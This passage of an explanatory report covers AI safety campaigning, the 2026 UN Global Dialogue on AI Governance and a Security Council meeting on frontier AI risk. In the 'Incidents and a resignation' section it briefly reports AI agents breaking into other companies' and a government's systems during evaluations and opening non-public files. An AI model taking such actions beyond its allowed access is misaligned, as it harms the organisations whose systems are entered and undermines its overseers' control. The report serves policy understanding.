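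A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The ban would have no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause FLI called for in its 2023 letter, and would not apply to ordinary AI products.

More than 100,000 people signed. Hinton and Bengio were among the first, along with Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. All three had signed the May 2023 sentence about extinction, which called the danger a global priority but, unlike this statement, did not ask them to stop.

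Critics pointed out that nobody can say how much scientific agreement or public support is enough, so the conditions might never be met. Supporters would answer that a new medicine also stays off the market until its maker has shown that it works. The comparison is imperfect, because drug regulators use agreed tests and no such test exists for superintelligence.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 went furthest in building a coalition. Its theme is keeping people in charge of AI, which can cover jobs and children as well as extinction. It lists about 40 organisations, including FLI, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the left-wing Progressive Democrats of America, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. In 2023 the AFL-CIO had signed the letter calling the Bletchley Park summit a missed opportunity.

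A long list of signatories shows that groups agree on some wording, but it is weak evidence that they would commit money or votes to the same bill. A teachers' union and an organisation that fears human extinction can both want people to stay in charge of AI, yet disagree completely about which law to pass first.

Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to turn such agreement into votes by recruiting volunteers in the states that vote early in American presidential primaries. The volunteers will go to campaign events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. The organisation wants whoever wins in 2028 to take serious executive action in early 2029, and eventually wants countries to agree not to build AI that nobody can control. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August.

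Humans in Control warns that its plan could fail if local groups grow too slowly to matter by 2028, if people care about jobs and child safety but not about loss of control, or if volunteers end up promoting policies that do nothing about the gravest risks. It also accepts that public pressure alone will not produce an international agreement. It takes donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

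### Does public pressure help or hurt?

Some evidence supports Anton Leicht's warnings that a mass movement would drift from its founders' aims and discredit the people who advise governments privately.

The drift has already begun inside PauseAI. A founding director of its Australian group, commenting on the article by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI's current campaign uses fear of job loss to introduce people to the subject. That may bring in many more people, but some of them would presumably be satisfied by a law that protected their jobs and did not restrict superintelligence.

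Violence is also a danger. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to StopAI, a small group whose members block entrances and deliberately risk arrest. StopAI said that he had left and that it was committed to non-violence. PauseAI has tried to protect itself from such people by writing a code of conduct, refusing to work with groups that it expects to encourage violence, and reserving the right to stop any national group that breaks the rules from using its name. These measures let PauseAI control who speaks for it, but newspapers can still connect it with other people.

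Experiments support part of the worry. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the psychologists Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had people read about protests for several causes. Those who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway or damaging property, became less supportive of the movement, mainly because they saw the protesters as immoral and identified with them less.

But a disliked radical group can make a moderate one look better. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab and three colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The study doesn't rule out other causes. Climate change was also a familiar subject by then, whereas someone who first hears that AI could cause human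 extinction from a protester on a motorway might dismiss everyone who mentions it. Most of PauseAI's protests are peaceful marches that inconvenience few people, so neither study is strong evidence about their effects.

Da Rui and Fournes rely more on what politicians have told them. At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. This fits Da Rui and Fournes's theory that a good briefing changes a politician's opinion and only voters can make it safe for the politician to act on that opinion. But this was one remark at a friendly event, and asking for more public support can also be a polite way to refuse.

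ControlAI's figures count against the theory, at least in Britain. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. ControlAI estimates that these produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every thousand or two thousand emails. Private briefings produced most of the rest. The emails may have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, but the most successful public campaign in the field mostly persuaded politicians as insiders do, by talking to them one at a time.

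Older campaigns offer better evidence that the number of people taking part matters. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. The government added a climate bill to its programme 18 months after the campaign started, and the bill became law two years later. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations and a public that already believed climate change was a problem, and no AI safety group has anything comparable.

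The clearest American example is from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. AI safety groups had opposed it alongside state attorneys general, unions, children's charities and conservative politicians who disliked technology companies. The measure's supporters lost despite having better access to the White House. The safety groups were a small part of the coalition, and they were defending states' power to make laws, which is easier to unite people around than any particular law.

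Despite warnings that public campaigns would harm insiders, nobody seems to have documented a case in which officials stopped listening to an AI safety adviser because of a march or a petition. Such a case might never become public, since an official can just stop returning calls. But California's legislators passed a second bill after a bitter public fight over the first, and the British government kept its testing institute while ControlAI was campaigning against the government's policy.

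## July–December 2026: the United Nations and new attention from governments

The United Nations (UN) held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments had promised such a meeting in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025, together with a scientific panel to inform it. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate.

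| | AI summit series | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A country offers to host | A General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus |
| Governments taking part | Those the host invites | All 193 member states may attend |
| Agenda | The host decides | Two co-chairs arrange topics listed in the resolution, after public consultation |
| Scientific report | International AI Safety Report | Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
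| Outcome | A declaration or statement for governments to endorse | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Next meeting | Geneva, June 2027 | New York, May 2027, the last under the present mandate |

When the General Assembly created the two bodies, WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* contrasted them with the first three summits, which had produced only non-binding pledges. The contrast is slightly too generous to the UN, since the Dialogue can't bind anyone either and its participants don't even sign a text. The Dialogue's advantage is that governments can take part without relying on the host to invite them.

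The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their summary reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). EJIL: Talk! gives the UN website's figure of 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, which may include people who registered but did not attend.

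The United States took little part. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, are therefore not quite right to call the country absent in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). But sending an adviser to a meeting with 60 ministers was a fairly clear sign that Washington did not consider it important.

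### The scientific panel

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and independent review, according to the press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

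The members wrote their first report in three months, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* by 王 and 陈 (2026), two reporters for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. They published it a week before the Dialogue. The report warns that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

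Those findings, now in a UN document, are close to what AI safety organisations had been telling governments for years. But the panel's remit is much wider than theirs. Its seven-part report also covers human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, and describes links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Diplomats from countries with almost no such computing power might find that more alarming than anything in the chapter on control.

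Like the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, the panel's report makes no policy recommendations. The co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Participants in a July discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues saw opinion on AI risks converging across the summer's meetings, and credited this partly to the two reports. Some of the agreement between the reports must come from Bengio's role in both, so governments should not treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

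Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel did not establish its independence in its preliminary report. A wide field of candidates helps, but readers also need to know how the members reach their conclusions and who sees the drafts.

### Who got into the Dialogue

From January to June, the co-chairs gathered opinions through regional meetings, online sessions and more than 1,500 written submissions. Civil society sent the largest share of the submissions, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. The co-chairs also asked how to run the Dialogue and what it could add to existing meetings. Hosts of the AI summits had seldom asked such questions.

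More than 1,000 organisations other than governments attended, including companies, universities and campaign groups, but they needed permission. Richardson (2026), a participant, describes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* a closed meeting for delegates the organisers had vetted.

Some of the outsiders spoke from the main platform, whereas five months earlier, in New Delhi, the organisers had kept civil society out on the day heads of government spoke. On the second day of the UN dialogue, Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote in the segment for senior government officials on behalf of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a digital-rights network with members and associates in over 60 countries. Chima was uneasy that governments were rushing to build institutions for AI before they had finished working out how to govern the internet (*APC's keynote address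 at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, 2026).

AI safety organisations were less prominent. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held a side event with an institute at Tsinghua University. Xue Lan, the Chinese policy scholar who co-hosted the event, argued that science depends on open cooperation, according to 王 and 陈. The Simon Institute's role was modest but sensible for a small organisation that wants Chinese and Western researchers to keep talking.

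The week also brought a dispute over the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had just launched. Its roughly 44 members include several heads of state, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that civil society and academics got no places, and that some of them objected in an open letter. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, said that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. Access Now announced a rival meeting called "Not AI for Good".

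The commission has no power to make rules. It is meant to widen access to AI and the internet, and the ITU modelled it on a 2010 broadband commission. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people were still offline. Exclusion from the new commission may make little practical difference to campaigners, but it suggests that the UN will invite civil society to a consultation more readily than to a committee that includes chief executives.

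### What the Dialogue could do

Governments struggled to agree even on the Dialogue's purpose. An EJIL: Talk! analysis found references to international human rights law in the statements by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay. The statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights at all. According to the analysis, wider access to AI technology was the one recurring theme that might lead to real commitments.

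Aneja and Gupta object to that theme's assumption that more AI is good for a country and that having too little is the problem, because it leaves out who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology". They also found that the Dialogue largely avoided discussing AI in war and domestic surveillance, and that speakers seldom named the companies or governments responsible for the harms they described.

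Aneja and Gupta mainly object that the UN can gather people but cannot turn what they say into obligations. Many of the harms under discussion were already well documented, so discussing them again would achieve little. They want the Dialogue to set clear expectations for frontier AI companies, including compulsory disclosures and "enforceable red lines". AI safety organisations had used nearly the same words in their Global Call for AI Red Lines the year before. The two groups would probably draw different red lines, but both consider voluntary promises too weak.

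Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thought binding global rules were unachievable in the current political climate. Stokel-Walker suggests that technical standards may matter more in the meantime, since whoever writes the tests decides what counts as safe. Chinese institutions are better prepared for this than Western ones. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's work on evaluating large models. An American company's security strategist, who chairs an ITU study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

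The Dialogue also competed with other international initiatives on AI. In June France invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a club of rich democracies. Later that month 34 countries signed an American statement in favour of growth through AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. An AI safety organisation with a dozen staff can't follow as many of these initiatives as a large technology company, which can send somebody to each.

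### Incidents and a resignation

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a paper on AI agents just before world leaders gathered in New York in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

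Anthropic had also reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached systems belonging to outside companies during similar tests. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and opened non-public files, The Indian Express reported.

Also in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The warning was hard to dismiss as marketing because it criticised Anthropic itself. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. By then the heads of both companies had called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

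These events probably did more than any campaign to change the diplomatic mood. For years AI safety organisations had asked politicians to worry about something that might happen, and officials could reasonably put it off. Now one company had suffered a break-in, and a prime minister had to explain another. Some of the organisations had already done work that helped explain the incidents. METR, for instance, had spent three years studying how models behave in tests, so it could investigate within weeks.

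Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed runaway AI as an existential threat alongside climate change and inequality.

### The Security Council meeting

As president of the Security Council in September, France convened a meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

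The Security Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to show that AI belonged on its agenda. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. This was a change of emphasis from the country's own AI summit 19 months earlier, where safety had been part of one of five themes.

Four people briefed the Council before its members spoke. Bengio went first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then spoke by video.

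| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents; international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing news of weaknesses and threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess models and verify promises; common tests and a system for notifying serious incidents |
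| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents do; more use of open-source AI |

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of these requests, but omits the request for licensing, which Stanciuc reports. All four speakers wanted governments to learn about AI incidents sooner. This aim is modest and useful, and a country can support it without deciding how likely extinction is.

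Altman also said that companies should not build a system unless they can show strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Like the Seoul commitments, this leaves each company to judge its own evidence, whereas Bengio asked for licensing, which would give that decision to a government.

He was also the only speaker to challenge the companies directly. He told ambassadors that some people suspected the companies' warnings were a stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. He then said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," rejecting the companies' usual defence that competition prevents them from slowing down.

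That does not remove the risk of falling behind a less careful rival. Amodei's requests for verification and common tests address this risk more directly. If states could check what foreign developers were doing, each company would have less reason to fear that a rival was using a slowdown to overtake it.

Delangue's briefing was the least alarmed, although his company had been the victim. He thought the greatest danger was "asymmetry", with only a few companies and countries having powerful AI. He warned against science-fiction imagery and against letting fear drive decisions. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on openly available models, but Hugging Face's experience is a real example of safeguards getting in a defender's way.

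### Where the governments stood

The United States opposed any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump said the government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

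China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said that development and security deserved equal weight. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to take sides, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He did not name the United States, but this was a complaint about its trade policy, as it was building an alliance to secure its supplies of chips and minerals.

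Britain and France came closest to what AI safety organisations wanted. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, for governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing, and for stronger defences against misuse (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). France's Barrot wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He said AI's capabilities should develop only as fast as people's ability to understand and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require companies to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, but Barrot did not explain who would enforce this.

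Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each country should decide how and that international talks should be between governments. Such talks would largely exclude outside organisations.

All five countries are permanent members of the Council, and any of them can veto a resolution. Given the American and Russian positions, the meeting could not lead to binding rules.

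The most practical result that week came from direct talks between the United States and China, which had been discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow" deal between them on incidents. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two leaders then had dinner with technology executives, including Altman. The American government evidently objects less to agreements about AI than to ones that would give authority to an international body.

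### Whether safety organisations had a seat

None of the four people who briefed the Council represented an AI safety organisation. Bengio came closest, as the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. When he addressed the Council in September 2025, the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* listed him as LawZero's scientific director. In 2026 he spoke as co-chair of the UN's own panel, which gave him more authority with diplomats. The role also made it harder to separate him from LawZero, in which he had an interest, because he asked, among other things, for agreements to promote the kind of AI it works on.

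No trade union or digital-rights group gave a briefing either. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* had reported that two Chinese companies would brief the Council, but neither did. The four speakers were three heads of American companies and one Canadian scientist, although the Council wanted the whole world to govern AI.

Many of the executives' requests resembled ones that AI safety organisations had already made. METR and others had pressed for common tests, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines had pressed for a list of forbidden uses. In September Amodei was still asking for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which should be one of the easiest to agree on. But the executives left out the demands that would cost their companies most, such as a ban on superintelligence, which neither Altman nor Amodei proposed.

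Miliband told the Council that "the founders of this technology" had come with a stark warning, and ended by saying that they had warned the world. His speech shows that the founders had persuaded him, or at least that he found them useful to quote. He was probably also being polite to the guests. Still, to convince other governments, he chose to rely on people who were selling the technology, even though non-profits had been giving the same warning since before some of their companies existed.

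Political funds that supported AI safety could threaten politicians' seats in the American midterm elections. This gave campaigners there a means of pressure that they did not have through UN briefings in New York.

### Agreement and priority

A government that says AI should be safe may still give another goal priority. In the written submissions to the UN Dialogue, governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building (the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

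The people and organisations that wrote to the UN chose to do so, and civil society wrote more than any other group, so their answers don't measure public opinion. "Safety" could mean several things to them, from chatbots that don't harm children to AI that stays under its developers' control. An AI safety organisation therefore can't count every answer that mentions safety as support for its agenda.

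The difference between governments and everyone else is still informative, because governments decide what the UN does. It helps explain why the New Delhi declaration left out catastrophic risk. It also suggests some caution about the 128 speeches that mentioned AI in September, because a president who mentions AI to ask for data centres is not supporting people who want to restrict them. The UN's own summary of the speeches lists fair access among the leading topics, alongside control and accountability.

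Tanner and colleagues asked their participants how global bodies should choose between the two priorities. To some extent, those bodies don't have to choose. A country with no experts cannot test a model or judge a company's safety framework, so training officials and building testing centres would serve both aims. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, argued in Geneva that developing countries lack the means to assess and audit AI. AI safety organisations could make the same case for capacity-building. They would find the rest of the list harder to support, because cheap computing power for everyone makes frontier AI harder to control.

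### The meetings of 2027

Three processes will compete for attention in 2027. The UN Dialogue meets again in New York in May, during a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Geneva AI summit follows on 21 and 22 June. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union.

The Dialogue has the least certain future because its mandate covers only the May session, while the scientific panel has three years. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Aneja and Gupta want regular regional meetings with their own resources, and a formal way for evidence from affected communities to shape the agenda. The panel's next report will inform the May session. Before then, the panel plans to publish shorter papers on child safety, the environment and which AI governance methods are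 effective.

For Geneva, Velasco and colleagues still want a lasting secretariat and a separate track on advanced AI, while human-rights groups want civil society to help set the agenda. The Swiss organisers have a practical reason to listen to both. Their summit comes only weeks after every UN member has had a chance to discuss AI in New York, so another broad discussion would add little. A small group that worked out how to test frontier models or report incidents would be easier to justify, and the four briefers at the Security Council had all asked for something similar. But a small group would also revive the complaint about exclusive guest lists that followed Bletchley Park.

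Britain has promised to put AI "at the heart" of its G20 presidency. Miliband listed jobs, children, cyber security, biological risks, national security and financial stability as subjects, and he wants countries to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. He also spoke of bringing together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which AI safety organisations and trade unions can cite when they ask to be included.

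The British government has refused ControlAI's request to support a ban on superintelligence, so Britain is unlikely to put a ban on the G20 agenda. Testing standards and incident reports have a better chance, but even these will need American consent because the G20 works by consensus. Kratsios told the Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
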